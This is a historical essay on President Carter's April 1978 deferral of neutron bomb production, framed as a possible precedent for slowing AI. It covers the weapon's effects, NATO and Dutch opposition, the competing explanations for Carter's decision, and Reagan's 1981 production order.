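# Carter's 1978 neutron bomb deferral as a precedent for slowing AI

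## The neutron bomb and Carter's decision of April 1978

People debating whether governments could slow AI development look for earlier cases in which a state held back a technology it knew how to build. One possible example is President Jimmy Carter's decision on 7 April 1978 to defer production of the neutron bomb, after ten months of controversy in the United States and Europe.

The neutron bomb, officially the enhanced radiation weapon, is a small thermonuclear weapon that releases more of its energy as neutron radiation, and less as blast and heat, than an ordinary nuclear weapon. Despite the name, the US Army wanted it as a warhead for Lance, its short-range missile in Europe, and as a shell for its eight-inch guns. Carter deferred production in April 1978 but did not cancel it, and his successor, Ronald Reagan, approved it in 1981.

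### How the weapon works

Every hydrogen bomb contains a small fission bomb, which splits heavy atoms to produce the heat needed to fuse light ones. In a neutron bomb the light atoms are deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each fusion releases 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, and a single fast neutron carries away about 14 MeV of it, according to *How to Calculate Effects of Tactical Low-Yield Enhanced-Radiation and Fission Warheads* (Sandmeier, Battat and Hansen, 1982), a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. A neutron bomb is designed to let these neutrons escape, as *Understanding the Effects of ERWs and Salted Devices* from HDIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, describes. In ordinary thermonuclear weapons, designers can surround the fuel with uranium, which splits when the neutrons strike it and adds to the explosion.

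A fission neutron has about 2 MeV of energy on average. A fusion neutron has seven times as much and so travels farther through air. Steel armour protects a tank crew well against blast and heat but poorly against neutrons. Hydrogen-rich materials stop neutrons best, and the water and fat in the human body are rich in hydrogen. Sandmeier and colleagues estimate that half the dose from a fusion weapon reaches the people inside a medium tank with 15 centimetres of steel.

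A neutron warhead that draws half its energy from fission would release a little over 40 per cent of its energy as radiation. Vardamis, a US Army lieutenant colonel, quotes 80 per cent in *The Neutron Warhead*, a 1978 article in the Army War College's journal, but that is the figure for pure fusion (14 out of 17.6 MeV). He quotes 5 per cent for a fission warhead.

### Why NATO planners wanted it

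The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had far more armour in Europe than NATO. Senator Sam Nunn, the weapon's leading supporter in Congress, put the advantage at three to one, and Vardamis put it at four to one in tank divisions. Since 1968 NATO had planned to meet an invasion with conventional forces and battlefield nuclear weapons before turning to the long-range American arsenal. The battlefield would have been West Germany, so NATO would have been firing nuclear weapons into the country it was defending, and American planners doubted that Moscow believed it would. A warhead that disabled tank crews and spared the next town looked like a more believable threat.

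Opponents feared the weapon for the same reason. If a president would be readier to fire it, it would lower the nuclear threshold, the point in a war at which a side would first use nuclear weapons. Supporters replied that only the president could release any nuclear warhead, and that the decision to use nuclear weapons at all was so grave that the type of warhead would hardly affect it. But if the type of warhead hardly matters to the president, it is hard to see why it should matter to Moscow, as supporters also claimed. Vardamis, who did not oppose the weapon, thought a future president might well be tempted to use it. He also doubted that sparing West German towns would do much to deter a Soviet army that showed little concern for them.

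The neutron warhead's physical advantage is that its blast damages a smaller area. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. By this rule, a 10-kiloton fission warhead (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) has about 2.15 times the blast radius of a 1-kiloton neutron warhead, and so damages about 4.6 times the area.

Radiation follows a different rule. Sandmeier and colleagues count each kiloton of fusion as 16 kilotons of fission, because it yields about six times as many neutrons and each does 2.7 times as much harm at a distance of one kilometre. A 1-kiloton warhead that is half fusion and half fission then has the radiation of an 8.5-kiloton fission weapon (0.5 + 16 × 0.5), close to the 10 kilotons of its rival. These are the distances they calculate for the two, with the ratio of areas worked out from them:

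| Effect on the ground | 1 kt, half fusion (burst at 100 m) | 10 kt, fission (burst at 200 m) | Area, fission to neutron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 rads: disables a tank crew at once | 710 m | 800 m | 1.3 |
| 5 psi of blast: serious casualties | 500 m | 1,350 m | 7.3 |
| 5 cal/cm² of heat: second-degree burns | 570 m | 2,100 m | 13.6 |
| 50 rads: tolerable for people nearby | 1,760 m | 1,760 m | 1.0 |

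The radius that mattered to the Army was thus 710 metres for the neutron warhead and 800 metres for the fission warhead. A dose of 16,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) outside a tank falls to about 8,000 inside. Much smaller doses also kill, but slowly, and Vardamis points out that crews at the edge of the lethal zone could probably have kept fighting.

The blast ratio of 7.3 is well above the 4.6 given by the simple rule. Part of the gap exists because only about half of the fusion energy goes into blast, which gives the small warhead the blast of a 0.75-kiloton fission weapon and raises the expected ratio to about 5.6. As for the rest, Sandmeier and colleagues warn that cube-root scaling does not hold between these two cases and that all their figures have wide margins of error. A reference article from EBSCO gives somewhat smaller areas for the 10-kiloton weapon. It puts the area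 in which tank crews would be disabled at 1.5 square kilometres and the area of damaged buildings at nearly 5, compared with the 2.0 and 5.7 implied by the Los Alamos distances.

As the bottom row of the table shows, people in a village a mile away would receive about the same radiation from either weapon. The neutron warhead would produce less blast and heat, but it would still wreck whatever stood close to it, so the popular picture of a device that kills people and leaves buildings standing was wrong. Vardamis quotes an official explanation that NATO would fire neutron warheads as part of a package of perhaps 30 to 50 nuclear shells and missiles.

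### From the 1958 concept to the Washington Post report

Samuel Cohen, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, worked out the idea for the neutron bomb in 1958 as a consultant to the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. He always said it took him 15 or 20 minutes with a slide rule, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017). A test succeeded in 1962, but the laboratories could not persuade the Pentagon to pay for replacing the battlefield warheads it already had. Before the controversy began, the Army did field a neutron warhead on Sprint, a missile for shooting down other missiles, but retired it in 1975 after a few months.

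Interest in a battlefield version revived in 1973, as officials looked for ways to make limited nuclear force in Europe more credible. In 1976 the Defense Department asked the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the agency that developed American nuclear weapons, to go ahead with neutron warheads for Lance and the eight-inch gun. The United States presented the Lance programme to its NATO allies that year as a routine improvement (Viola, 2015, *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*). President Gerald Ford signed ERDA's funding request in November 1976, in his last months in office.

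Carter inherited the programme, but Viola finds that neither he, his transition team nor his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, knew of it. The secretaries of defense and energy knew of the warhead and foresaw no trouble. On 6 June 1977 the Washington Post ran a front-page story by Walter Pincus, headlined "Neutron Killer Warhead Buried in ERDA Budget", which described a weapon "specifically designed to kill people through the release of neutrons". The Pentagon had hidden little about such weapons. The Post had described them in 1959, Congress had debated them openly in the early 1960s, and witnesses had testified in public about the new ones a few months before the story. Almost nobody had paid attention, however, and many commentators concluded that the Pentagon had hidden the weapon. Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, later said that without Pincus's articles the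 Army would have deployed the warheads and "nobody would have noticed".

Within weeks, the Senate considered an amendment from Mark Hatfield, a Republican from Oregon, to remove the money. It defeated the amendment by 43 votes to 42 on 1 July, after a two-hour closed session, according to *Neutron Bomb*, an episode of the television news programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report broadcast that month.

Carter favored keeping the option to deploy the neutron bomb. On 11 July he wrote to Senator John Stennis that the weapon would strengthen deterrence by making a NATO response more credible. The next day he told reporters that he had not known what was in the bill and had not decided whether to deploy the weapon, but that it "ought to be one of our options" (*The President's News Conference*, 1977). He argued that it would do less damage than other nuclear weapons if NATO ever had to use one on occupied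 allied territory. He also guessed that any first use of nuclear weapons might escalate quickly and without control, and said NATO could stop an invasion without them. Those two beliefs implied that the neutron warhead would be of little use. On 21 July he nevertheless wrote to Melvin Price, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, that the warhead contributed to deterrence and that he wished "to maintain the option".

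In November, Congress gave Carter the authority and funds to produce the weapon, but required him first to submit his decision to both houses as being in the national interest. Either house could then have tried to stop production. Representative Ted Weiss of New York, who led the weapon's opponents in the House, described the provision as a right of veto for both houses. Because production could not start without this submission, Carter could hold it up by doing nothing, and Weiss noted that he had already let an October date for the decision go by.

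### The plan with the NATO allies

Over the autumn and winter, American officials made repeated trips to Europe to try to settle who would commit first. Carter wanted the European governments to promise to accept the weapon before he agreed to build it. They wanted him to decide on production first, as earlier presidents had done with the roughly 7,000 nuclear weapons the United States had placed in Europe.

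By March 1978 the negotiators had a compromise, which several participants and observers described that April in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*. The United States would announce production while offering to negotiate with the Soviet Union. If the Soviets made no adequate concession while the Americans were building the warheads, the allies would accept deployment. The drafters worded the plan so that the Dutch would not have to veto it and Italy, Denmark and Norway could assent by staying silent. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, was to announce it on 20 March.

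Accounts differ on how binding the allied promise was. Nunn said that the allies "were ready to sign up" and had taken exactly the position Washington had asked them to take. Richard Burt, the New York Times reporter who covered the negotiations, called the European side of the bargain vague. Carter reviewed the draft, found the assurances too weak, and cancelled the meeting with little explanation to the governments that had prepared for it.

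According to Burt, Carter realized in mid-March that the plan would commit him to production unless he stopped it, and by the end of the month he was leaning towards cancelling the weapon. In early April, Burt reported that Carter had decided against production, which the White House denied. As Carter flew home from Africa, Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, sent him an urgent cable, and advisers who wanted to keep the weapon used German alarm to reopen the question. Air & Space Forces Magazine likewise describes two decisions, one against production, which Carter made on a fishing trip in Georgia, and a later one to present the result as a postponement. If that is right, Carter had been ready to cancel the weapon, and deferral was his fallback.

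### The statement of 7 April 1978

Carter's *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* (1978) is four short paragraphs long. Speaking to a group of editors early that afternoon, Carter called the text "carefully drafted" and declined to elaborate for a day or two (*Interview With the President*, 1978). He had given it to NATO leaders in advance, and they were basing their own responses on its exact wording.

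Carter's April 1978 statement opens, "I have decided to defer production of weapons with enhanced radiation effects." The deferral did not cover research or design. He set no length for the delay and no date for a review. He left the "ultimate decision" for later and defined it narrowly, as a decision about putting "enhanced radiation features into our modernized battlefield weapons". He assumed that the modernised weapons themselves would exist.

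In the second paragraph, Carter said he had ordered the Defense Department to proceed with modernising both the Lance nuclear warhead and the eight-inch weapon system, "leaving open the option of installing the enhanced radiation elements". He had asked Congress to preserve the same option the previous July. The Army would get new nuclear warheads for its missile and its gun, but it would have to wait for the enhanced radiation components that would go inside them.

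Carter tied the final decision only loosely to Soviet behaviour. He said it would be "influenced" by how far Moscow held back in building nuclear and conventional arms and in deploying forces that affected the security of the United States and Western Europe. That covered nearly everything the Soviet military did. He did not specify any missile or number of tanks, or ask Moscow to give up neutron weapons of its own. The wording also left him free to build the weapon after Soviet concessions, or to keep waiting without any. Nunn called the result an "invisible bargaining chip".

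The March plan had also linked the weapon to Soviet concessions, but the United States would have produced the warheads while it bargained, and a Soviet concession could have prevented only their deployment. Under Carter's April decision, production itself would depend on Soviet conduct. Seymour Weiss, a former State Department official, objected that American representatives had themselves told the allies that an offer to negotiate before production would carry no leverage.

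Carter gave no reason for the deferral in the four paragraphs. He mentioned the allies only to say he was consulting with them, and he ended by promising to keep strengthening NATO's forces, "both conventional and nuclear".

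## Whether European opposition caused the deferral

Carter's statement gave no reason for the deferral, so his advisers and later historians have offered their own explanations, which overlap more than their proponents usually acknowledge. Some say he deferred the weapon because European governments, under pressure from voters and their own parties, would not commit to taking it. Others say he found it morally repugnant. Viola argues that Carter thought it had little military use and was not worth a political fight.

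### The opposition in Europe

European politicians began questioning the neutron bomb within weeks of the Washington Post story. On 28 June 1977 Hein Roethof, a Social Democrat in the Dutch parliament, asked his government whether the weapon would lower the nuclear threshold. On 21 July Egon Bahr, who had designed West Germany's policy of opening to the Soviet bloc, published an article titled "Is humanity going mad?", in which he called the bomb "a symbol of the perversion of thought". Bahr was a leading member of the Social Democratic Party, which led West Germany's government under Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, and the article appeared in the party's own magazine.

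The largest campaign was in the Netherlands. *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis* (van Dijk, 2015) reconstructs it from Dutch, German and American archives. The Dutch Communist Party launched "Stop the Neutron Bomb" in August 1977 and eventually collected 1.2 million signatures in a country of about 14 million people. In February 1978 the Protestant Council of Churches warned the cabinet that it would appeal to its members' consciences. Roelof Kruisinga, the Christian Democratic defence minister, resigned over the weapon on 3 March, and on 8 March the lower house passed a non-binding resolution against production. On 19 March, the day before the North Atlantic Council was due to discuss the plan, 50,000 people gathered in Amsterdam.

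The Dutch cabinet could not easily ignore this. Its parties held 77 of the 150 seats in the lower house, and six Christian Democratic members, later joined by about four more, did not consider themselves bound to support it. Many ministers also shared Kruisinga's doubts. They discussed only procedure, and van Dijk suspects they feared where a debate on the weapon itself would lead.

West Germany mattered more, since most of the warheads would have gone there. In September 1977 the American embassy in Bonn reported that Schmidt supported deployment on military grounds but was moving very cautiously because of resistance in his own party. That month he told Brzezinski that he would probably need two or three years to build a majority for deployment in his coalition. In January 1978 his cabinet's security committee set out its terms, for senior American officials only. West Germany would accept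 the weapon if arms talks with Moscow failed and if at least one other country did too.

The only other suitable hosts were Belgium and the Netherlands. On 7 March Dutch officials told the Germans that deployment on Dutch soil was out of the question. Belgian officials privately conceded that the weapon would have to be deployed if arms talks failed, but their government was not eager to volunteer. On 4 April Carter met Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, and asked him who would publicly commit to deployment, adding, "Would you do it alone?" Genscher could only repeat the official position, and three days later Carter announced the deferral.

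That sequence is the best evidence that European opposition caused the deferral. Protest had helped rule out the Netherlands as a host, and no other country had volunteered, so Schmidt's condition that there be a second host could not be met.

### Carter's moral unease

Men who worked with Carter recalled his personal aversion to the weapon. Viola collects their accounts, some from Vincent Auger's 1996 study of the affair. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, wrote that "the president's innermost self rebelled". Brzezinski said in 1997 that Carter found the weapon "morally abhorrent", although he named the lack of support in Europe first. The historian Gaddis Smith argued in *Morality, Reason, and Power* (1986) that no other major decision of the presidency rested so heavily on Carter's personal judgment. His chief advisers had unanimously recommended against deferral.

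This explanation accounts well for the timing. Carter stopped a plan that his senior advisers supported and the allies were about to endorse, which is hard to explain as routine caution. The best-known anecdote of the affair is a version of this explanation. William Woessner, who handled Central European affairs at the State Department, told it in an oral history published by ADST, an American association that interviews retired diplomats. He said Carter knelt by his bed one night, talked to God, and woke up convinced that the weapon was immoral. Woessner called this "the famous story" and did not claim to have heard it from anyone who was there. He added that nobody had ever explained the reversal to his satisfaction.

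Carter's own statements suggest that he did not defer the neutron bomb out of moral revulsion. In July 1977 he said in Yazoo City, Mississippi, that he did not think it "more wicked or immoral" than existing nuclear weapons. Van Dijk finds no mention of moral qualms about it in Carter's memoirs or in a long 1982 interview. Carter also used the April 1978 statement to order new nuclear warheads for the same missile and gun, which would be odd if moral revulsion had motivated him.

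Much of what the advisers described was concern about reputation. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, recalled Carter's worry "about being depicted as an ogre". Brzezinski said that Carter did not want his administration "stamped forever" as the one that introduced bombs that kill people and spare buildings. Carter had trained as a nuclear engineer and knew that this popular picture was wrong, but it would still have hurt his reputation. His worry was at least partly a response to what people would say about him, so some of the evidence that he acted from conscience is also evidence that he responded to public pressure, American as well as European.

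Andrew Young, the ambassador to the United Nations, may have appealed to Carter directly. Brown and Richard Burt, the New York Times reporter, both told van Dijk in 2014 that Young had helped sway the decision against the weapon in mid-March. But when Burt was asked about Young on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report three days after the deferral, he said only that Young might have had a role. Carter wrote to Young's biographer in 1991 that he could not recall Young trying to influence him on the subject.

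### Viola's case for military doubt

Viola rejects both morality and European resistance as causes. He argues that Carter expected any use of nuclear weapons to escalate, so he saw little value in a warhead designed for limited nuclear war. In Viola's account, Carter and Brown both thought neutron warheads were not very important to NATO's nuclear forces in Europe. By the end of 1977 Carter had concluded that the political damage outweighed the military benefit, and he was unwilling to use political capital to persuade the West Germans.

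The argument fits the doubts about limited nuclear war that Carter had expressed in July 1977. It also explains how he could tell the crowd in Yazoo City that the neutron bomb was a better weapon to use than the existing warheads, and still decline to push for it.

The evidence that Carter thought the weapon useless is weak. In September 1977 Brzezinski told Schmidt that the president considered it militarily useful. At a White House meeting in November, the senior national security officials, including Brown, agreed that the United States should produce it, and Carter wrote "OK" on the recommendation. In his memoirs he wrote that neutron weapons had "a major tactical advantage" over those they would replace, a line that Viola acknowledges in a footnote. Carter probably thought the gain was modest, in which case the political drawbacks decided the matter.

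Viola describes the weapon's political disadvantage as "manifested primarily by West German reluctance to accept home-soil deployment", which is almost the explanation he set out to reject. Elsewhere he writes that Carter would have approved the weapon in 1978 if the Europeans had shown more interest, or if Carter had thought it militarily advantageous.

Carter seems to have had less to lose at home. James Goodby, who worked on the NATO plan at the State Department, told ADST that domestically Carter had "a free ride" and could have made either choice. Van Dijk says that American opinion turned against the weapon in 1977, but Viola reports that the public favoured developing it and that Carter's approval rating fell by eight points after the deferral. In Congress, 62 members signed Ted Weiss's letter urging Carter to stand firm against production, but others accused him of weakness, and he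 had already cancelled the B-1 bomber the previous summer.

Sherri Wasserman, who published the first full-length study of the affair in 1983, gave Congress more weight and argued that it had narrowed Carter's practical choices. Auger doubted that opposition in Congress had turned Carter against the weapon, and Viola agrees. van Dijk suggests that Congress could still have mattered because it had required Carter to certify that production was in the national interest. Since the warheads were meant to defend Europe, he could hardly do that unless the Europeans said they wanted them.

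The "political costs" included public pressure indirectly. Schmidt was reluctant largely because of his party, where Bahr had made the weapon a moral issue. These costs and European opposition therefore overlap too much to be treated as rival causes.

### The memorandum of August 1978

On 2 August 1978, almost four months after the deferral, Carter wrote to Brzezinski about the neutron weapons again. He said he would be "willing to produce & deploy" them "if Europeans will commit to accept them". Viola quotes this at the start of his first chapter.

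The note is evidence against moral revulsion as the reason for the deferral, because someone who finds a weapon abhorrent does not usually offer to deploy it on request. It is also evidence against the claim that Carter deferred production because the weapon had no military value, since a European promise would not have made it more effective against tanks.

Viola could reply that the note shows the calculation he describes, in which a weapon of small value may be worth building only once the allies have removed the political drawbacks. That is a fair defence of his cost-benefit account, but it gives up his case against the European explanation, because the decision would change with the European answer even if Carter's view of the weapon stayed the same.

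Carter wrote the note after months of criticism, and he may have found it easy to offer something he did not expect the allies to take up. But he was writing privately to his own adviser, so he had little to gain by posing. The note also matches what he and his officials had said before. At the November 1977 meeting they had agreed to seek West German consent to deployment as a precondition for production, and on 4 April 1978 Carter put the same point to Genscher. In 1982 he told interviewers that he had not wanted to develop another new weapon without being sure somebody would deploy it.

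### What the protesters changed

Protesters might have persuaded Carter that the neutron bomb was a bad weapon, or they might have made it too politically risky for allied governments to request it. The evidence for direct persuasion is weak. Kruisinga wrote a personal letter urging Carter to decide against production, but van Dijk found no copy in the Carter Library and thinks it may never have been sent. Carter and Vance both mention the Dutch parliament's resolution in their memoirs, so they had noticed it, but nothing shows that it changed Carter's view of the weapon.

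There is also no good evidence that Carter blamed the Dutch in particular. Robert Hunter, who served on Brzezinski's staff, recalled that Genscher told Carter the Germans would deploy the weapon "only if the Dutch will deploy it", but in another interview he named Belgium instead. According to the German record of the meeting, Genscher claimed that the Dutch position was still open. Van Dijk concludes that Carter acted on a more general sense that political support for the weapon had never materialised.

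The effect on allied governments is much clearer. Vance reported that nobody in NATO had objected before the story broke. In early July 1977 Pentagon officials were still telling Dutch diplomats that deployment would be a matter for Washington and Bonn alone. By 1 September, Schmidt was writing to Carter about "passionate and sensitive" reactions in West Germany and insisting that the whole alliance share the decision. Vance had already told Carter that the Europeans would accept the weapon if pressed, but "would breathe easier if you should cancel". In November two of Brzezinski's staff warned that no amount of public education would quiet the criticism.

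Even so, the governments were prepared to go along with the March plan, which let the reluctant ones stay silent. On 20 March, after Carter had called off the meeting, Reginald Bartholomew of Brzezinski's staff recorded the Germans, and even the Dutch and Danes, as saying "we were ready to do it—had our people in line". George Vest, the assistant secretary of state for European affairs, told ADST that Schmidt complained he had had to threaten to resign to get Bonn to agree.

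The protests had made it politically risky for European governments to ask for the weapon publicly, but they could still accept it quietly. Burt said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that European leaders wanted to be able to tell their critics that they disliked the weapon but had to respect Washington's wishes. Earlier presidents had let them do this. Carter wanted the allies to share the political criticism, and Burt thought he had never told them about the change. Once Carter insisted on a public commitment, the leaders' fear of their own voters almost amounted to a veto.

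Carter may also have overestimated the opposition and acted partly because he expected Germany to back out. Vest said that Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, had told him that Brzezinski warned the president the Germans were about to do so. Vest was sure they were not. The story is third-hand, however, and hard to reconcile with Brzezinski's efforts to save the programme.

### The Soviet campaign

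Supporters of the weapon blamed Moscow for much of this opposition, and Moscow did campaign hard against the weapon. The Soviet government called on communist parties in the West to oppose the neutron bomb. On 5 January 1978 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, sent Carter a letter solely about the bomb. The State Department forwarded it to the American delegation at NATO in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*.

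The Dutch security service later reported that the Dutch Communist Party coordinated closely with Soviet and East German officials. The party had lost five of its seven seats in the May 1977 election and needed both a popular cause and better standing with Moscow. According to the security service, it sought non-communist partners while keeping control of the campaign against the neutron bomb, and tried to infiltrate the Interchurch Peace Council, a leading Dutch peace group.

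The CIA estimated that it would cost the United States more than $100 million to duplicate the whole Soviet campaign. Van Dijk cannot tell what the figure is based on and thinks it is high. He compares it with an estimate that East Germany spent about half a million guilders (roughly $250,000 at the time) opposing the weapon, a fifth of which went to the Dutch party. The comparison is loose, because East Germany was only one of the sponsors and the CIA was estimating what a similar campaign would cost the United States, not what Moscow had spent.

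Money and organisation do not explain why 1.2 million Dutch people signed, though they can help to collect signatures. The communist party had only two seats in parliament, so its followers alone could not account for that many signatures. Roethof had raised his objections and Bahr had published his article before the communist campaign officially began. An official in the Dutch foreign ministry scribbled "nonsense" beside the claim that the neutron weapon was much less dangerous to civilians. The CIA itself wrote that Moscow had reinforced "strong indigenous anti-war and anti-nuclear sentiments".

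Moscow had also aimed its campaign at West Germany and Belgium, with less effect. In late March 1978 the Dutch ambassador in Moscow reported Soviet disappointment that agitation in those countries had not had the same spectacular effect as in the Netherlands. This difference would be hard to explain if Soviet effort had been the main cause of Dutch opposition. The campaign probably made that opposition larger and better organised, without creating it.

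Soviet support for the protesters may even have helped prevent the weapon's cancellation, because it gave Carter's advisers an argument against cancelling. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, argued in November 1977 that the administration could not drop the weapon, because that would let a Soviet propaganda campaign succeed. By Viola's account, Brzezinski persuaded Carter the following spring to defer the weapon instead of cancelling it, partly to avoid looking weak in the face of Soviet opposition.

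### Without the protests

Without any controversy, the Army would very likely have received its neutron warheads. Brown thought so, and the programme's routine progress before June 1977 supports this view.

It is harder to say what Carter would have done if the Post had run its story and most Europeans had been indifferent. He would still have worried about his image, and Congress might still have asked him to certify the weapon. West Germany would still have wanted another country to host it too, since Goodby described its refusal to be the only host as longstanding policy. But Schmidt would have faced less resistance in his party, and a Belgian or Dutch government could have offered to share the deployment at much lower risk. Genscher might then have had an answer to Carter's question. Judging by the August memorandum, Carter would probably have gone ahead, though no document settles the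 question.

The same protests under a different president would probably have failed. Goodby told ADST that if Carter had simply told his officials to go ahead, they could have done so with very little damage in Europe. The NATO plan was ready on 20 March, after the Dutch resolution and the Amsterdam demonstration. The protests were probably necessary for the deferral, but they worked only because Carter wanted the allies to commit themselves in public. The Soviets did not expect the deferral. On 28 March, more than a week after Carter had called off the NATO meeting, the Dutch ambassador in Moscow reported that they feared the Dutch government's official position would largely cancel out the effect of the protests.

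## What was built after the deferral

In the first Soviet comment on Carter's statement, the news agency Tass said that Carter simply wanted to prepare Western European opinion for deploying the neutron bomb later (*Moscow: U.S. Move 'Mere Tactics'*, in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, 1978). The British journalist Harold Jackson took a similar view in *Neutron Bomb Waiting, Ready to Go* (1981), written for The Guardian when Reagan approved production. He argued that the Pentagon had pushed ahead whatever the politicians said, and that Reagan's order was "little more than overt acceptance of the status quo".

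If they were right, the deferral was a public gesture and the programme never stopped. The alternative is that Carter did hold the weapon back and Reagan reversed his decision. Which is correct depends on what American weapons plants made between April 1978 and August 1981, and the evidence on that is patchy.

### Components without warheads

Production activities on the Lance and eight-inch warheads stopped in October 1977, before Carter decided on the deferral, and resumed in October 1978. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile*, a chapter of Cochran, Arkin and Hoenig's (1984) reference book on American nuclear weapons, gives these dates.

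In April 1978 one of Carter's spokesmen said that modernising the two weapons straight away would avoid any delay if the president later chose the neutron version. But in October, The Economist's *Neutron Bomb Wait* (1978) reported that Carter had still not chosen among several modernisation schemes, and that at least six months had been lost. In June a committee had publicly urged him to go further and stockpile every component in the United States, according to the newspaper article *Neutron Bomb Support*. The committee warned that without such stocks, installing neutron weapons in Europe would take years even if he changed his mind. Carter most likely ordered the components in October 1978, since The Economist reported that month that he was still undecided, and production work restarted the same month.

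One version of the Lance warhead would have worked as a fission weapon until someone inserted a container of tritium, which would have turned it into a neutron warhead. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the whole 1978 programme similarly, saying that the new warheads would be convertible and that the government would not make the "special component" without a separate decision. The government eventually set the convertible Lance design aside for the W70-3, a dedicated neutron warhead.

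Viola goes further, arguing that from 1978 to 1980 Carter had the plants make all the essential components but not assemble them, so that in practice production began under Carter, not Reagan. His best evidence is the record of an Oval Office conversation on 13 March 1980, in which Carter told Franz Josef Strauss, the conservative premier of Bavaria, that "we are still building the neutron bomb, including tritium containers for the warheads".

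Carter had reason to sound firm, because Soviet troops had been in Afghanistan for less than three months. Viola also connects the boldness of the remark to the invasion. The tritium containers are also not conclusive evidence, because the ordinary Lance warheads probably used some tritium too. Still, Carter called the containers parts of the neutron bomb, and he had no obvious need to invent so specific a detail. Viola's other evidence is weaker. Early in 1980 Vance spoke of strengthening American nuclear forces in Europe over the previous three years, but he did not mention neutron warheads.

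According to Jackson, the Senate Armed Services Committee complained in 1979 that nobody was making the components Carter had authorised, and Congress later ordered the work to begin. The complaint is evidence against the early date. But Jackson thought the Pentagon had been getting its way anyway. It had received special supplies of tritium, and by August 1981 the parts were waiting at Pantex, the Energy Department's assembly plant near Amarillo, Texas.

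These accounts are consistent if the plants resumed work in October 1978 on parts that any new warhead would need and started on the tritium components later, between the senators' complaint and Carter's talk with Strauss. Viola would then be right that Carter built most of the weapon, but would have dated the production of the full set of components too early.

The component work was not much of a secret, though Viola presents it as a finding from newly declassified papers. Cochran and colleagues took the date of the restart from House hearings on the 1980 budget. In August 1981 the Christian Science Monitor, in *Neutron Bomb: Why It Worries the Russians*, described the components as part of the decision Carter had announced in April 1978. That overstates the announcement, which only left room for the neutron parts, but newspaper readers could still learn about the components in 1981. The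 archives added Carter's own confirmation.

### Reagan's order of August 1981

Reagan had favoured the neutron bomb since the original controversy. In April 1978, when he was hoping to run for president, he said it "could be the ideal deterrent" (quoted in Biddle's *Neutron Bomb: An Explosive Issue*, 1981). In February 1981, weeks after Reagan took office, his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said the United States would "very probably" want to deploy it in Europe. The European governments remembered 1978 and did not want another dispute over it. They were already defending plans to install two other American weapons, the Pershing II missile and a ground-launched cruise missile, against protests at home.

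Reagan avoided having to ask the allies for anything by keeping the warheads in the United States. He approved them on 9 August, according to Viola. The government released a censored copy of his directive in 2008, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2012) has examined. It authorised "production and stockpiling" of weapons whose name is censored, "with stockpiling being restricted to the United States". On 10 August Weinberger announced that assembly had begun and that finished warheads could go overseas within hours, according to *The United States Announces Production of Neutron Bombs* (Rogers, 2023). The Monitor reported that the flight to Europe would take eight hours and that the warheads would go only if the allies requested or permitted it.

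Reagan took all the blame for the weapon, which Carter had wanted the allies to share, and in exchange he gave up stationing the warheads in Europe, where the Army planned to use them.

On 13 August, Reagan told reporters that the decision did not escalate the arms race. He said Moscow was complaining because the United States was at last answering a Soviet build-up that years of arms talks had failed to curb. Viola adds that a stockpile in the United States showed Moscow that Washington had not given up modernising its nuclear forces for Europe. He also thinks the Iranian hostage crisis and the invasion of Afghanistan had made approval less risky at home than it would have been in 1978.

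Tass wrote of Reagan's "cannibalistic instincts". Some Western European officials worried about a new surge of pacifism and neutralism, according to Time's *Despite Some European Fears, the U.S. Decides to Build the Neutron Bomb* (1981). But Helmut Schmidt and NATO's secretary-general, Joseph Luns, endorsed the decision to build the bomb.

The Monitor called the reaction a "big row", while Viola says the decision passed "with few ripples". The protests were loud, but no European government had to agree to anything, so the protesters had no decision by their own governments to block.

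### The stockpile

According to figures from the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference on nuclear arsenals, the United States built 705 neutron warheads for the Lance missile and the eight-inch gun. The archive's table also includes the earlier Sprint warhead.

| Carrier | Neutron warheads | Production | Out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint interceptor (W66) | 70 | June 1974 to March 1975 | August 1975 |
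| Lance missile (W70-3) | 380 | August 1981 to February 1983 | by September 1992 |
| Eight-inch gun (W79) | 325 | July 1981 to August 1986, including fission shells | mid-1980s to September 1992 |

The Sprint warheads remained in storage until 1985, so the United States owned 70 neutron warheads throughout Carter's deferral, though these were not meant for use against tanks.

The plants made 550 shells for the eight-inch gun, well short of the 800 that planners had intended. Of the 550, 325 were neutron shells and 225 worked by fission alone. The July 1981 start is a little puzzling, because it comes before Reagan's approval, and Hans Kristensen of FAS puts the start in August or September. If July is right, workers may have assembled the first shells without their neutron parts, since Cochran and colleagues describe those parts as insertable.

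The Lawrence Livermore laboratory designed a third neutron weapon, a smaller shell for the 155-millimetre gun. The government cancelled the version with a neutron option in October 1983 and the fission version in September 1990, so the Army never received either.

None of the Army's neutron weapons went to Europe. Cochran and colleagues say the Army stored the eight-inch shells at Seneca Army Depot in New York. They also list South Korea as a possible location, but Viola concludes that the Army never deployed its neutron weapons.

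### Other countries' neutron bombs

France revealed in 1978 that it was considering a neutron bomb, and in June 1980 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing announced that it had tested one. France began production in 1982 and cancelled the programme in 1986. Carter's deferral evidently did not dissuade the French, and by the time they gave up the weapon, the United States had already made several hundred.

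Brezhnev responded to the deferral by saying that the Soviet Union would not begin production either, and he invited Carter to join him in a ban. Carter declined, saying the promise meant nothing because the Soviet Union faced no threat from huge tank armies and had no use for the weapon. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the West German Social Democrat Egon Bahr believed by the early 1980s that the Soviets had tested a neutron bomb. The Soviet government was also promising to build the weapon if the United States deployed it.

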